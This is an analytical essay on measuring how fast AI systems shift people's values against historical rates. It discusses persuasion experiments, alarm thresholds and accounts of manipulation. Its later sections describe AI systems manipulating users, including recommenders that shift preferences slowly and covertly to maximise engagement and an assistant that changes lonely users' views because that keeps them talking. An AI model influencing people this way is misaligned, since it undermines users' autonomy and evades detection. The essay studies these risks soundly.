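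The comparison groups also differ, and many of them used AI too, often for good reason. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares chatbots' influence with that of organized public discussions called Deliberative Polls. Six of its twelve topics concern chatbots themselves. People might change their minds about chatbots simply by using one, so the control group talked with a chatbot about travel. This isolates the effect of the conversation's content, but it can't show how people's views would have developed without AI, which is the baseline we need for a comparison with the past.

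It is also uncertain how often people have such conversations when they aren't paid to. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to spend 15 minutes debating policy with a chatbot. But people who talk with AI may do so hundreds of times a year, and no experiment has tested whether the small lasting effect of each political conversation adds up.

Randomized trials, like the studies of Brazilian television, miss any effect that reaches everybody. If AI changes what newspapers print or what friends say to each other, it influences the control group too, so the difference between the groups will understate AI's total effect.

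Surveys that follow the same people for years and record their AI use and values could fill part of this gap, but such evidence is still scarce. It would need careful interpretation because people choose how much to use AI. In Kirk's British sample, the people who turned to AI for company or emotional support tended to be young and to use AI heavily for other things. Their values may already have been changing faster than other people's, so researchers would need interviews from before they began using AI this way.

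## How do AI's effects compare with historical rates on one scale?

Experiments report a shift in points, and surveys report a trend in points per year. Dividing the first by the second leaves a number of years:

year-equivalent = shift caused by the influence ÷ past yearly pace on the same question

If a chatbot raised acceptance of divorce among its users by 3 points, and acceptance had been rising by 0.6 points a year, the shift would equal five years of ordinary change. This unit is easy to grasp but can mislead, because readers may think "five years of change" describes a whole country when it may describe a few hundred volunteers on one afternoon.

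### Party hostility, the published precedent

Researchers who study hostility between American political parties already convert their results this way. They usually ask people to rate their warmth toward the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, Santoro and Broockman (2022) paired Democrats with Republicans for video calls about their idea of a perfect day. Only some participants learned that their partner supported the other party. After about 12 minutes, those who knew felt 9 degrees warmer toward the other party's voters than those who didn't. Santoro and Broockman equated this with reversing more than two decades of growing hostility, but the effect had vanished three months later.

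In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues applied the same conversion to an experiment on social media feeds. They built a browser extension that re-ordered people's X feeds in real time. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of content, such as support for partisan violence, and the extension treated a post as hostile if it contained at least four. About one in ten posts in the participants' ordinary feeds met that threshold.

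The experiment lasted ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, and the extension left feeds unchanged for the first three. Two trials then ran in parallel, each with a control group whose feeds stayed as they were. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91 percent. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23 percent.

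The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group did. People who had seen more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these effects with 3 and 3.6 years of change in party hostility. Three quarters of the participants noticed no difference in their experience of X, so probably few were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

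The figures in years are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the first effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, which at the same pace equals about three months to nearly six years of change.

The two studies also use different historical rates to convert their effects into years. The figures in the feed experiment imply that hostility grew by about 0.7 degrees a year, while those for the video calls imply less than 0.45. At 0.7 degrees a year, the calls would have reversed 13 years of change instead of more than 20. The choice of measure may explain part of the difference between the rates. Between 1978 and 2016, the gap between Americans' warmth toward their own party and toward the other one grew by about half a point a year, but ratings of the other party alone can change at a different rate.

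The conversion also doesn't carry over to other countries. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, found that over four decades party hostility rose more in the United States than in any of the 11 other countries they studied. It fell in six of them. In those six, a feed that made people 2 degrees colder would push against the trend, so its effect couldn't be described as "three years of change".

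In *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, a summary for the journal's publisher, Beckwith repeats the three-year figure and adds that nobody knows whether the effects last. He also quotes a commentary by Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, who warn that findings about Twitter four years ago may not hold for X today.

### From the people reached to the whole population

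The three-year figure compares a change among the study's participants with the historical pace for all adults, including those who never open X. Piccardi and colleagues recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5 percent political. If such people made up a tenth of American adults (an invented share), the same effect would warm the national average by about 0.2 degrees, which is less than four months of change at the historical pace.

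A simple estimate makes the missing steps explicit:

population shift = share reached × effect on those reached × persistence × net direction

Persistence is the share of the effect that remains after a stated time. Net direction is the share of users the system pushes one way minus the share it pushes the other way, assuming all pushes are equally strong. It is 1 if every push goes the same way and 0 if they cancel out.

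Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system reaches 30 percent of adults and moves their approval of something by 5 points, and that a third of the effect remains a year later. If the system moves all of them in the same direction, the net direction is 1 and the national average a year later has moved by 0.30 × 5 × ⅓ × 1, or 0.5 points. If it moves 60 percent of them toward approval and 40 percent away from it, the net direction is 0.60 − 0.40, or 0.2, and the average has moved by 0.1 points.

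| Illustrative case | Population shift | At the median American pace (0.24 points a year) | At the record pace (1.7 points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pushes one way | 0.5 points | About 2 years | About 3.5 months |
| Net direction of 0.2 | 0.1 points | About 5 months | About 3 weeks |

Someone who divided the original 5 points by the median pace would have announced 21 years of change.

How much the half-point shift speeds up change depends on whether it repeats. If it happens once, when people first start using the system, it adds about two years of typical change and then stops. If the system caused a new half-point shift every year, opinion that was already moving in the same direction at the median pace would move three times as fast.

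The half-point shift looks larger when compared only with change within cohorts. Americans' broad conservatism changed by about 0.09 points a year, and at that pace half a point would take more than five years.

When the net direction is 0.2, the average barely moves because people shift in both directions, but 30 percent of adults still end up an average of 1.7 points from where they would have been.

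### Which term matters most

The formula multiplies its terms, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. Each term's influence on the result therefore depends on how widely it varies in practice. The table changes one term at a time and keeps the others at their values in the first case.

| Term | Range tried | Population shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Share reached | 1% to 80% | 0.02 to 1.3 |
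| Effect on those reached | 2 to 13 points | 0.2 to 1.3 |
| Persistence | 15% to 100% | 0.2 to 1.5 |
| Net direction | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |

The ranges for effect and persistence roughly match the results of the persuasion experiments. Reach has by far the widest range. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the same point about online content generally. The most popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

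The low figure for reach comes from an attempt to recruit people for political conversations. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot raised support for cheaper state college tuition for immigrants without legal status by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained after five weeks. But when they advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered $1 for a conversation, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the ad wrote at least two messages. They estimate that showing the ad to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, a population shift of 0.04 points.

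People in paid surveys are probably also more attentive than people at home. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video ad's effect in a survey would carry over to real viewers. Their median answer was 14 percent, and the range was 1 to 60 percent. If the median applied to chatbots, the half point in the example would shrink to 0.07 points.

Nobody knows whether it applies, and the assumption can reverse a conclusion. Chen and colleagues estimate that chatbots could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for video ads. But they counted all of the chatbots' effect and only 1 percent of the ads' effect, the lowest of the experts' answers. With the experts' median answer, the ads would cost about $7 per voter, less than the chatbots.

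These figures are for a campaign that has to find an audience. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news even when AI is everywhere, and argues that lasting change in public opinion is hard to produce at scale. That seems right for politics, but I am less confident that it holds for family, religion and work, because people may bring up a failing marriage or a hated job with an assistant they already use, without being paid to.

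AI's effect on the people it reaches depends on what they would have done otherwise. *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (Tappin) makes this point about judging chatbots in general. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband, and its answer makes her 5 points more accepting of divorce. If she would otherwise have asked an online forum and become 4 points more accepting, the chatbot is responsible for only 1 point.

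### Whether the pushes line up

A country's teachers, priests and newspapers push people in many directions. If a few AI models take over much of that work, the models could push people in the same direction, even though no one planned it.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models from five families to rewrite people's arguments and posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning. The models still shifted the opinions in the text, and the shifts tended to be in similar directions across families, for example toward gun control and against atheism. The researchers suggest that overlapping training data may be the reason.

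The models' stated opinions correlated only moderately with these shifts (r = 0.41). Their answers to direct questions were favorable to atheism, but their edits tended to make posts about it less favorable. A developer who tested a model only by asking for its opinions could get even the direction of its influence wrong.

A single instruction can also bias an AI feature in the same direction for every user. X has a button that asks its AI model, Grok, to explain a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the feature from its published instructions and tested it on 78 posts about abortion, half on each side. When a post supported abortion rights, 35 percent of Grok's statements backed the post and 10 percent opposed it. When a post opposed abortion, more than half of its statements backed the post and 4 percent opposed it. The researchers traced the difference to one guideline that told Grok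 to challenge mainstream narratives. They found no significant bias without that guideline.

Grok's explanations leaned against abortion, while edits by Google's Gemma leaned in favor of it, so the effects of rival products can partly cancel out. If 70 percent of users had a model that leaned one way and 30 percent had one that leaned the other, the net direction would be 0.4 (0.7 minus 0.3). These tests measured the slant of the text, not how far it moves readers.

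### Repeated use and social spread

The effect of one conversation is a poor guide to the effect of a tool that people use every week. Suppose someone talks with a chatbot once a month, each conversation moves her 5 points, and a third of her accumulated shift remains by the next one. Just before the second conversation, 1.7 points remain. After years of this, the shift remaining before each conversation is only 2.5 points (5 × ⅓ + 5 × ⅑ + …), because the old shifts fade as fast as new ones are added.

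Now suppose that each conversation also has a permanent effect of 0.2 points. Twelve conversations a year would add 2.4 points annually, which is faster than the record trends in American surveys. A permanent effect too small for most experiments to detect could therefore matter more in the long run than a large effect that fades.

*Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) combined 77 treatments for party hostility from 25 studies and found an average improvement of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, which faded within two weeks. In two large experiments, giving people several treatments at once or repeating them later didn't make the effect substantially larger or longer-lasting. Researchers have generally assumed that the effects of partisan media do add up over several exposures, though they fade after one, according to Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) in *Dynamic Persuasion*.

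A feed differs from a course of treatments because people rarely stop using it. Piccardi and colleagues point out that a platform that adopted their re-ranking would apply it continuously. The effect might then last as long as the ranking did, even if it would fade quickly afterward. Their experiment altered feeds for a week, which was too short to show whether people would get used to the change.

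People also influence one another, so a shift can spread to those who never use the system. Tsirtsis and colleagues model a network in which each person's opinion is a weighted average of their original view and the opinions they see from others, after an AI system has edited those opinions. In the simplest version, everyone is equally stubborn, influence in the network is balanced, and the AI edits every post. The average opinion then ends up shifted by

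(1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)] × one-off bias

Here λ is the weight people give to their original view, *m* is the weight the AI leaves on the opinion it edits, and the one-off bias is the average change from a single round of editing. If *m* is 0.9, the final shift is 4.7 times the one-off bias when λ is 0.1, 1.9 times when λ is 0.3, and 0.6 times when λ is 0.6, so in the last case the network dampens the bias.

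In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60 percent of whom let an AI edit their posts, the shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The half point in the earlier example can't simply be multiplied by 8.9, because that figure is the highest from a range of settings and applies to a slant in edited posts, not to a change of mind after a conversation. The shift also grew as the simulated users became less stubborn, whereas in repeated interviews most real adults seem to return to settled views. In the simple formula, spread can't amplify the bias once people give their original view at least half the weight.

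### Where the conversion fails

Most AI experiments measure opinions on questions that no long-running survey has included, so their effects can't be compared with a historical rate of change for the same question. If we use the rate for a different question, the result depends heavily on which one we choose. For example, a 13-point shift in opinions on British policy equals 54 years of change at the median American rate, but less than 8 years at the fastest recorded rate.

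Even when an experiment uses the same question as the historical survey, converting its effect into years of change may describe only one symptom of a larger change. Santoro and Broockman's video calls reversed two decades of rising hostility on the feeling thermometer, but none of nine related outcomes clearly improved, including people's willingness to reject candidates of their own party who violated democratic norms. Years of change in opinion also don't convert into years of change in behavior, since effects on opinion and behavior were almost unrelated in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

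The measured size and persistence of an effect depend partly on how researchers measure it. Chen and colleagues reported their immigration results in two ways. On a five-point scale, averaged over three related questions, the chatbot's effect was 0.36 points, or 9 percent of the scale's length, and 57 percent of it remained after five weeks. Measured as the share of people who supported cheaper tuition, the effect was 13 percentage points, and less than 40 percent of it remained.

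Standard deviations put AI's effects and historical changes in the same units, but the comparison still depends on which attitude is used for the historical rate. Rosenfeld found that the median American attitude moved by 0.0064 standard deviations a year. At that rate, the video calls' effect of 0.34 standard deviations would equal 53 years of change, whereas Santoro and Broockman calculated two decades for party hostility.

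A year-equivalent also needs a date attached, since the two decades from the video calls had shrunk to nothing three months later.

Dividing an effect by the historical rate of change gives unreliable results when that rate is close to zero. American support for legal abortion for a woman too poor to have more children has changed by about 0.1 points a year, so a 5-point effect would equal 50 years of change. Small errors in the measured rate can change that result greatly. The same effect would equal 100 years at 0.05 points a year and 500 years at 0.01, and at zero the calculation has no answer.

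Opinion can also move a good deal even when its long-run trend is flat. Support for legal marijuana rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s and then rose sharply, and Rosenfeld notes that measures of sustained change understate such swings. On a question like this, an AI system's effect could look like decades of change but be no larger than swings in either direction within living memory. Comparing the effect in points with the largest past swings on the same question is then more informative than converting it into years.

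## What pace of change should raise an alarm?

After researchers measure a shift in values, someone still has to decide whether it is fast enough to worry about. At least five tests could help, and they would detect different kinds of influence.

| Test | Where the line might go | What it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Faster than nearly all past change | About 1.5 points a year over ten years, a pace that 99% of American attitudes stayed below | A large shift in the national average |
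| Faster than cohort replacement allows | About 1.7 points a year at the extreme, and lower on most questions | Adults changing their minds |
| Lasting change on settled questions | New answers that the same adults still give two years later | Changes in views that adults rarely revise |
| The same shift in many countries | Several times each country's usual pace, in one direction | An influence that crosses borders |
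| A shift among heavy users of one system | A growing gap between heavy users and similar light users | An influence that reaches only part of the population |

The 99 percent line can be calculated from repeated surveys alone, but it differs between surveys. Rosenfeld puts it at 1.53 points a year in the General Social Survey and 1.76 in the American National Election Studies. Support for same-sex marriage rose by 1.76 points a year, so it would have crossed the General Social Survey line but only just reached the other.

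When values change faster than cohort replacement can explain, adults are changing their minds, but that happened before AI too. From about 1992, three generations of Americans, averaging about 20, 40 and 60 years old, grew less hostile to gay sex at the same time.

Vaisey and Kiley found 69 questions on which all three of their panels pointed to settled views, and these could serve as a watch list. One panel isn't enough to raise an alarm, because another 58 questions looked settled in at least one panel and changeable in at least one other. Their method can also detect lasting change when very few people have changed, and it can't show how many did. They link lasting change mostly to major public events. *Change in personal culture over the life course* adds transitions in people's own lives, so a panel with many newly married or newly retired people could raise the alarm even if AI had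 no effect.

If many countries shift the same way at once, a local scandal or election is an unlikely cause, while an AI model used in all of them is a plausible one. A single worldwide threshold for raising an alarm would work badly, however. In the *Cultural Churn* scores, a threshold of .05 would have flagged Egypt in every interval on record and the United States in none. It would also have missed Spain, whose score stayed between .012 and .014 for four intervals and then jumped to .044. Even a test that compares each country with its own past can mislead, because many countries can speed up together for reasons other than AI. Of the 26 countries with scores for both of the last two intervals, 17 had a higher score in the later one, although nearly all of its interviews took place before ChatGPT came out. Part of the increase probably comes from the later interval being longer.

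Comparing heavy users with other people comes closest to identifying a cause. Suppose acceptance of divorce rises by 6 points in two years among the tenth of adults who use an AI companion daily, and by 1 point among everyone else. The national average rises by only 0.75 points a year, well below the 99 percent line, but the gap between the groups is obvious. Heavy users may have been changing faster anyway, so it would help to also compare them with heavy users of a rival system. Like a randomized trial, this test would still miss an influence that spreads to light users.

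### Five alarms when nothing is wrong

A line that only the fastest 1 percent of attitudes cross will produce alarms even if AI does nothing:

expected false alarms = attitudes tracked × share beyond the line = 500 × 0.01 = 5

If the attitudes moved independently, the chance of at least one false alarm would be over 99 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). If AI really has sped up change in one other attitude and the test catches it, the researchers have six alarms, only one of which is real.

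Attitudes don't move independently, so false alarms tend to come in groups. The six gay rights questions in Rosenfeld's data changed by an average of 1.01 points a year, compared with 0.34 for all 483 attitudes. A dozen alarms on related questions may have a single cause, so they shouldn't count as separate pieces of evidence.

One remedy is a stricter line. To limit the chance of any false alarm among 500 attitudes to 5 percent, the line would have to be set where only about 1 attitude in 10,000 crosses it by chance. But a history of 483 attitudes is too small to show where that is.

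False alarms are much more likely when researchers measure change over short periods. The 1.53-point line comes from trends of at least ten years. If researchers instead compared two surveys of 1,200 people taken two years apart, on 500 questions that split the public evenly, sampling error would push about 67 questions over the line even if nobody's views had changed. Over ten years, sampling error would almost never do this, but a ten-year trend that starts with ChatGPT's release won't be complete until late 2032.

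Combining tests reduces false alarms without such a long wait. If 5 attitudes cross the line by chance in each round of checking, and a gap between heavy and light users appears by chance on 1 question in 20, we would expect an average of one false alarm every four rounds. That assumes the two tests give false alarms for unrelated reasons. If heavy users are mostly young and the young are leading a cultural change, that change can cause a false alarm on both tests.

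### Vietnam: a fast change that followed events

A shift can be large, real and much faster than usual even if nobody has tampered with people's values. The share of Americans who thought their country should have stayed out of Vietnam rose from 22.5 percent in 1964 to 56.9 percent in 1972. That rise was nearly three times as fast as the 99 percent line and much faster than cohort replacement could produce.

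Rosenfeld reports that opinion on a similar question, whether the war was a mistake, moved about 30 points in four years. Battlefield setbacks in those years made Americans less confident of winning. Someone who believed all along that a war is worth fighting only if it can be won might have supported this one in 1964 and opposed it in 1972 without changing that value.

An observer in 1972 who looked only at the pace of change might well have blamed television, which was broadcasting a war into American homes for the first time. To test that idea, the observer would have needed to know whether people who rarely watched the news had also changed their minds.

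Rosenfeld set his ten-year minimum partly to leave out subjects that were themselves changing, such as the war. An alarm threshold based on his list is therefore too low for opinions about wars, leaders or new technology. This will matter for AI, which can change people's circumstances as well as talk to them. If AI takes over much of people's work, they may start to say work is less important, even if no chatbot suggested it.

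### A push too slow to notice

The opposite error is to miss an influence because it is slow. Suppose an AI system adds 0.3 points a year to acceptance of some practice. No single year looks odd, and the trend stays well below 1.5 points a year. But after 25 years, the system has raised acceptance by 7.5 points. That is more than the 5.4-point change in the median attitude in the General Social Survey between its first and last measurements, which were typically about 25 years apart.

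A lower threshold would catch this push, but it would also flag a large share of ordinary trends. Adding up each year's departures from the expected course would work better, because small pushes in one direction accumulate while random ones cancel out. Researchers could also look at many questions together. If AI models lean a certain way on 500 questions and public opinion moves that way on 300 of them, the pattern may be worth investigating even if each shift is small.

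Both methods need a fixed baseline. If researchers recalculate the "normal" pace every decade, the new baseline will include the effects of a slow push.

### Was past change already too fast?

All of these tests use the recent past as a safe standard, but the economist Robin Hanson thinks it was far from safe. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he argues that values have been changing for centuries without enough testing to show which changes work.

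Hanson's argument starts from the claim that norms are much harder to test than tools. A fisherman can try a new net, count his catch and go back to the old net if he catches less. But a whole community has to live by a marriage norm, perhaps for generations, before anyone can see whether the community thrives. Hanson thinks competition between cultures used to do this testing. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* explains that he considers selection between cultures more important than change within them, and that there are now far fewer cultures and less war and famine to eliminate them.

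Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes Hanson's account of how this happened. States merged hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures into a few hundred national ones, and a single elite culture now spans the world. Activists also push for large changes that have little to do with whether a culture will last. He sees falling birth rates as the clearest symptom. He expects the population to shrink and innovation to stop within 50 to 100 years, after which insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, would slowly repopulate the world.

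If he is right, using the last fifty years as the standard for AI would make an unhealthy pace of change look normal. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he warns against being reassured that past change worked out, because he considers the present rate "pretty unprecedented".

Hanson's forecast that innovation will end is easier to dispute than his point about testing. Nothing Human calls the forecast the weakest part of his argument, and notes that Charles Jones, the economist whose model Hanson relies on, says his results are not a forecast. Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going, and that looks much more likely now than when he wrote. But AI wouldn't fix the underlying problem, and it could make it worse by speeding up value change further.

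A more basic objection, from readers of Overcoming Bias, is that calling a value "maladaptive" requires some standard outside our values. Hanson answers that a lineage without adaptive behavior soon dies out, so survival is a condition for achieving anything else in the long run. That is a fair answer, but a cruel culture can also survive, so survival can't be the only standard.

Another reader objects that ideas can disappear while the people who held them survive, and cites slavery as a practice that went out of fashion with few deaths. The American Civil War makes that a poor example, but the general point holds. People can compare ways of life, copy the ones that seem to work and drop the others, without waiting for a society to collapse. Hanson could reply that people copy what looks successful now, while the harm from a norm may take a century to appear.

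Some evidence also counts against his picture of a world with only one culture. In Overcoming Bias' *World Value Drift*, he calls the finding that countries' values have moved apart since 1981 mildly good news. He still thinks there is too little variety, because elites everywhere resemble the rich West and other people tend to follow elites.

I think Hanson's argument is a good reason not to treat the recent pace as safe, but it doesn't provide a better threshold for alarm. It also isn't clear that all earlier change was slow. In eighteenth-century Provence, the share of wills using secular language rose by about 0.7 percentage points a year, which would count as fast in a modern American survey.

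### The case for fast change

The rise in support for same-sex marriage between 1988 and 2016 would have taken almost two hundred years at the median pace of change in American opinion. White Americans' acceptance of Black neighbors also rose unusually fast between 1964 and 1976. Anyone who regards these changes as moral gains has to consider that limiting the pace of change would have harmed the couples who couldn't marry and the families who couldn't buy a house.

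Values that change slowly aren't necessarily right, either. Fernández argues that a culture's persistence doesn't show that it is or was the best available, because norms often work against some groups and those who benefit resist change. Cato Unbound's *Kanye West, the Internet, and Cultural Evolution* (2016) argues that if young people had only ever learned what their local elders wanted to teach them, we might still follow practices we now find abhorrent.

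The best reply is that people usually judge a change in values by the values that won. If American opinion had moved just as fast in the other direction, many people today might be calling that progress. In *Why Modernist Value Changes?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes the modern trend as a move toward avoiding suffering, enforcing norms less strictly and letting people be honest about their feelings. He sees this partly as a drift toward what comes easily to human beings, but many others would see less suffering and more honesty as moral progress.

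However that dispute is settled, a ban on fast change would have blocked some changes that people had good reasons for. But a few admirable cases don't show that fast change is harmless, because we remember them partly for turning out well.

### A past full of coercion

Force and propaganda have also changed values. Nothing Human quotes a scholar of Catalan who accuses the French state of destroying its regional languages so thoroughly that grandparents and grandchildren no longer shared a language. Fernández describes research finding that members of the African ethnic groups hit hardest by the slave trade still trust their relatives and neighbors less. She also cites a high-school curriculum reform in China that made students trust the government more and free markets less.

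Such episodes are hard to remove from the baseline. Polish families expelled from the country's former eastern territories after the Second World War lost most of their possessions, and their descendants came to value education more than other Poles do. The expulsion was coercive, but few people would want to undo this change in values. And if we removed every change that governments, churches or advertisers influenced, the baseline would have few changes left.

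A defender of the historical standard can reply that including coerced changes raises the limit, so exceeding it is a stronger reason for alarm. If a chatbot shifts people's values faster than schools, churches and governments did, that is worth knowing, whatever we think of those institutions. But a pace below the limit does little to show that the chatbot's influence is harmless.

How fast values changed in the past is therefore not a sound basis for a norm about what is acceptable. A norm needs a reason beyond precedent, such as the harm a change does or the way it came about.

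### When to investigate and when to intervene

A mistaken investigation does much less harm than a mistaken intervention, so investigating should require less evidence. Suppose six attitudes change fast enough to raise an alarm, but five of the alarms are false. Investigating all six makes sense if the harm this might prevent outweighs the time and money it takes. Restricting an AI system in response to each alarm would mean five mistaken restrictions and one correct one.

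An unusual pace is enough to justify an investigation. I would start one if a trend stayed above 1.5 points a year for a decade, if a country's values changed at several times their usual pace, or if the values of heavy users of one AI system diverged from those of similar people who rarely use it. Investigators would first check for changes in the question or the sample. Then they would look for an event that explains the shift, compare users with non-users, and run a randomized trial that asks the same survey question.

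Anyone who wants to intervene should be able to show that the system caused the shift, that the shift lasts, and that it harms people or came about by illegitimate means. Suppose two assistants each make their users 5 points more accepting of divorce within a year. One did it by accurately explaining what the law allows, and the other did it because it had learned that lonely people talk to it more. Attitudes changed at the same pace in both cases, but only the second assistant gives a regulator a reason to step in. A cap on influence that developers write into a system's objective is also an intervention, since it restricts the system before anyone has shown harm.

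These requirements should be stricter for some measures than for others. If a shift looks hard to reverse, waiting for complete proof may mean acting too late, so weaker evidence may justify a temporary step. For instance, a developer could withhold a new feature from a random tenth of its users for a few months. This is easy to undo and would create a comparison group, which nobody had for television during the Vietnam War.

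## Does fast change show manipulation?

Fast change does not by itself show manipulation. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what manipulation is, but their definitions concern how an influence works, what it aims at and what it does to a person's judgment. None of them includes how fast the person changes. Speed could still be a clue, but only if manipulation tends to change people faster than ordinary causes do.

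### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Some of these weaknesses, such as the tendency to go along with the crowd, are common to nearly everyone, while others are personal. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal documents in which Facebook claimed it could detect when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements, but an advertiser who knew when a teenager felt that way could choose that moment to sell a diet.

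An influence is hidden if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by asking themselves what was affecting their decision. Manipulation is hidden in this way, while persuasion, which offers reasons, and coercion, which leaves only one acceptable option, usually happen in the open. People who learn they were manipulated feel played, because they didn't understand their own motives at the time.

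A mild example is a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level. Susser and colleagues consider this plausibly manipulative because it works through a bias that customers don't notice. A nutrition label isn't manipulative, because it gives them something to think about. The placement may change a customer's lunch in seconds, while the label may take months to change her diet. But the difference doesn't depend on speed, since a striking label could change her mind at once by giving her something to think about, and the placement could change her tastes over ten years without her noticing its influence.

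If anything, a manipulator who wants to go unnoticed has reason to prefer slow change. A man whose view of marriage reverses within a month will probably notice, and so will his wife. If his view drifts over five years, neither of them may ever think to ask why.

*Autonomy and online manipulation* argues, in reply to Susser and colleagues, that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy rather than assume it does. This objection is about the harm manipulation does and doesn't affect whether fast change is evidence of manipulation.

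### Nagging, guilt trips and other open tactics

Many everyday forms of manipulation aren't hidden. The philosopher Robert Noggle gives the example of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone (*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026). The parent knows exactly what the teenager is doing and why. The same is often true of peer pressure and guilt trips. Susser and colleagues answer that when such tactics are visible, the person using them has usually tried and failed to hide them, and so has only attempted manipulation. That seems strained in the case of the phone.

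Noggle groups rival accounts of manipulation by the effect they attribute to it. On some accounts, manipulation bypasses reason. Read literally, this definition covers little besides subliminal messages, but if it includes every influence other than argument, it also covers a gruesome photograph on a cigarette packet and a clean shirt at a job interview, which few people would call manipulative. In more recent versions, manipulation makes people worse at responding to the reasons they have.

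Other philosophers describe manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator leads someone into a false belief, an unwarranted feeling of guilt or a fixation on something unimportant, as Iago does to Othello. This account fits deception but not nagging, which need not mislead anybody. Accounts based on pressure explain nagging and emotional blackmail, which make it unpleasant to refuse without making it impossible, but they can't explain how Iago manipulates Othello.

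Noggle himself proposes that manipulation works by getting people to make a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty belief or emotion, or giving in against their better judgment, as the tired parent does.

Michael Klenk focuses on the manipulator instead, arguing that manipulators disregard whether their method shows people any reason to think, feel or act as the manipulator wants. An AI recommender can be manipulative in Klenk's sense without deceiving anyone. It is enough that its training rewards whatever keeps people watching, whether or not they have a reason to.

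Of these accounts, Shlomo Cohen's comes closest to giving unusualness a role. Cohen doubts that manipulation has a strict definition, so he lists features that make an influence more or less manipulative, such as exploiting a vulnerability or having unwanted effects. One feature is how far the influence departs from what we would expect in the situation, but this doesn't depend on how fast the resulting change happens. For example, a surgeon who flirts with a patient to sell an operation departs far from what we expect of surgeons, even if the patient takes a year to agree.

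Manipulative tactics work at very different speeds. A false alarm can change someone's mind in a second, while nagging works because it goes on and on.

### Four marks of manipulation by AI

These accounts mostly describe people, who have motives. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask how an AI system might manipulate its users without its designers intending it. They propose four signs to look for.

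The first is an *incentive*. A system has one if changing a person would increase the reward it receives in training. Researchers can check for this by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. If a path runs from the system's actions, through the person's state of mind, to the reward, the incentive exists:

recommended videos → the user's tastes → time spent watching → reward

A system with an incentive to influence people may not act on it, since it may have had too little data or training to learn how. The second mark of manipulation is *intent*, which here doesn't imply consciousness. A system intends to influence someone if its behavior is best understood as a plan to use that influence to serve its objective. One possible test is to change how people respond and see whether the system changes its behavior in a way that preserves its influence.

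*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. *Harm* means they end up worse off, on balance, than if the system had not acted.

Carroll and colleagues find problems with defining manipulation by incentive, intent, covertness or harm. A system that acts at random could manipulate someone without any incentive to do so. Researchers don't agree on how to measure intent. Covertness is hard to define for a technology that even its designers don't fully understand. Manipulation can also do good. Countries that register people as organ donors unless they opt out get many more donors, partly because people don't bother to change the default. Noggle imagines a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into sticking to her decision may have done the right thing, though another way would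 have been better.

The paper addresses pace only indirectly, by criticizing earlier research for equating manipulation with "any significant change in preference". People change without being manipulated, and many of the changes are good for them, as when a news recommender keeps its readers informed. This objection is about the size of a change, but it applies equally to speed, because well-informed readers may change their minds quickly when the facts change.

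Carroll and colleagues give more reason to worry about slow influence. A recommender can't make someone addicted with a single video, but one that plans over many steps could shift a user's preferences a little at a time. Platforms have considered training their systems on long-term measures of engagement, partly to get rid of clickbait. Carroll and colleagues point out that this would also allow slow manipulation, which is harder to detect than a misleading headline.

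### Changes people would accept

Franklin and colleagues separate manipulation from permissible changes in preferences by looking at how people want their preferences to form. People generally accept changes that come from learning something new or deliberately working on their own character. They don't accept it when someone gets them addicted or gives them a desire they can't trace because they were unaware of the process.

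People also have preferences about which preferences to have. Someone with racist instincts may want to lose them. If so, they would rather change quickly than slowly, as long as the method is acceptable.

On this account, speed can still matter, because people can have preferences about how fast they change. A widow might want to reconsider her faith but not to lose it in the month after the funeral. An AI system that hurried her would violate that preference. But the limit on speed would come from her own preference, and another person might want to settle the same question within days.

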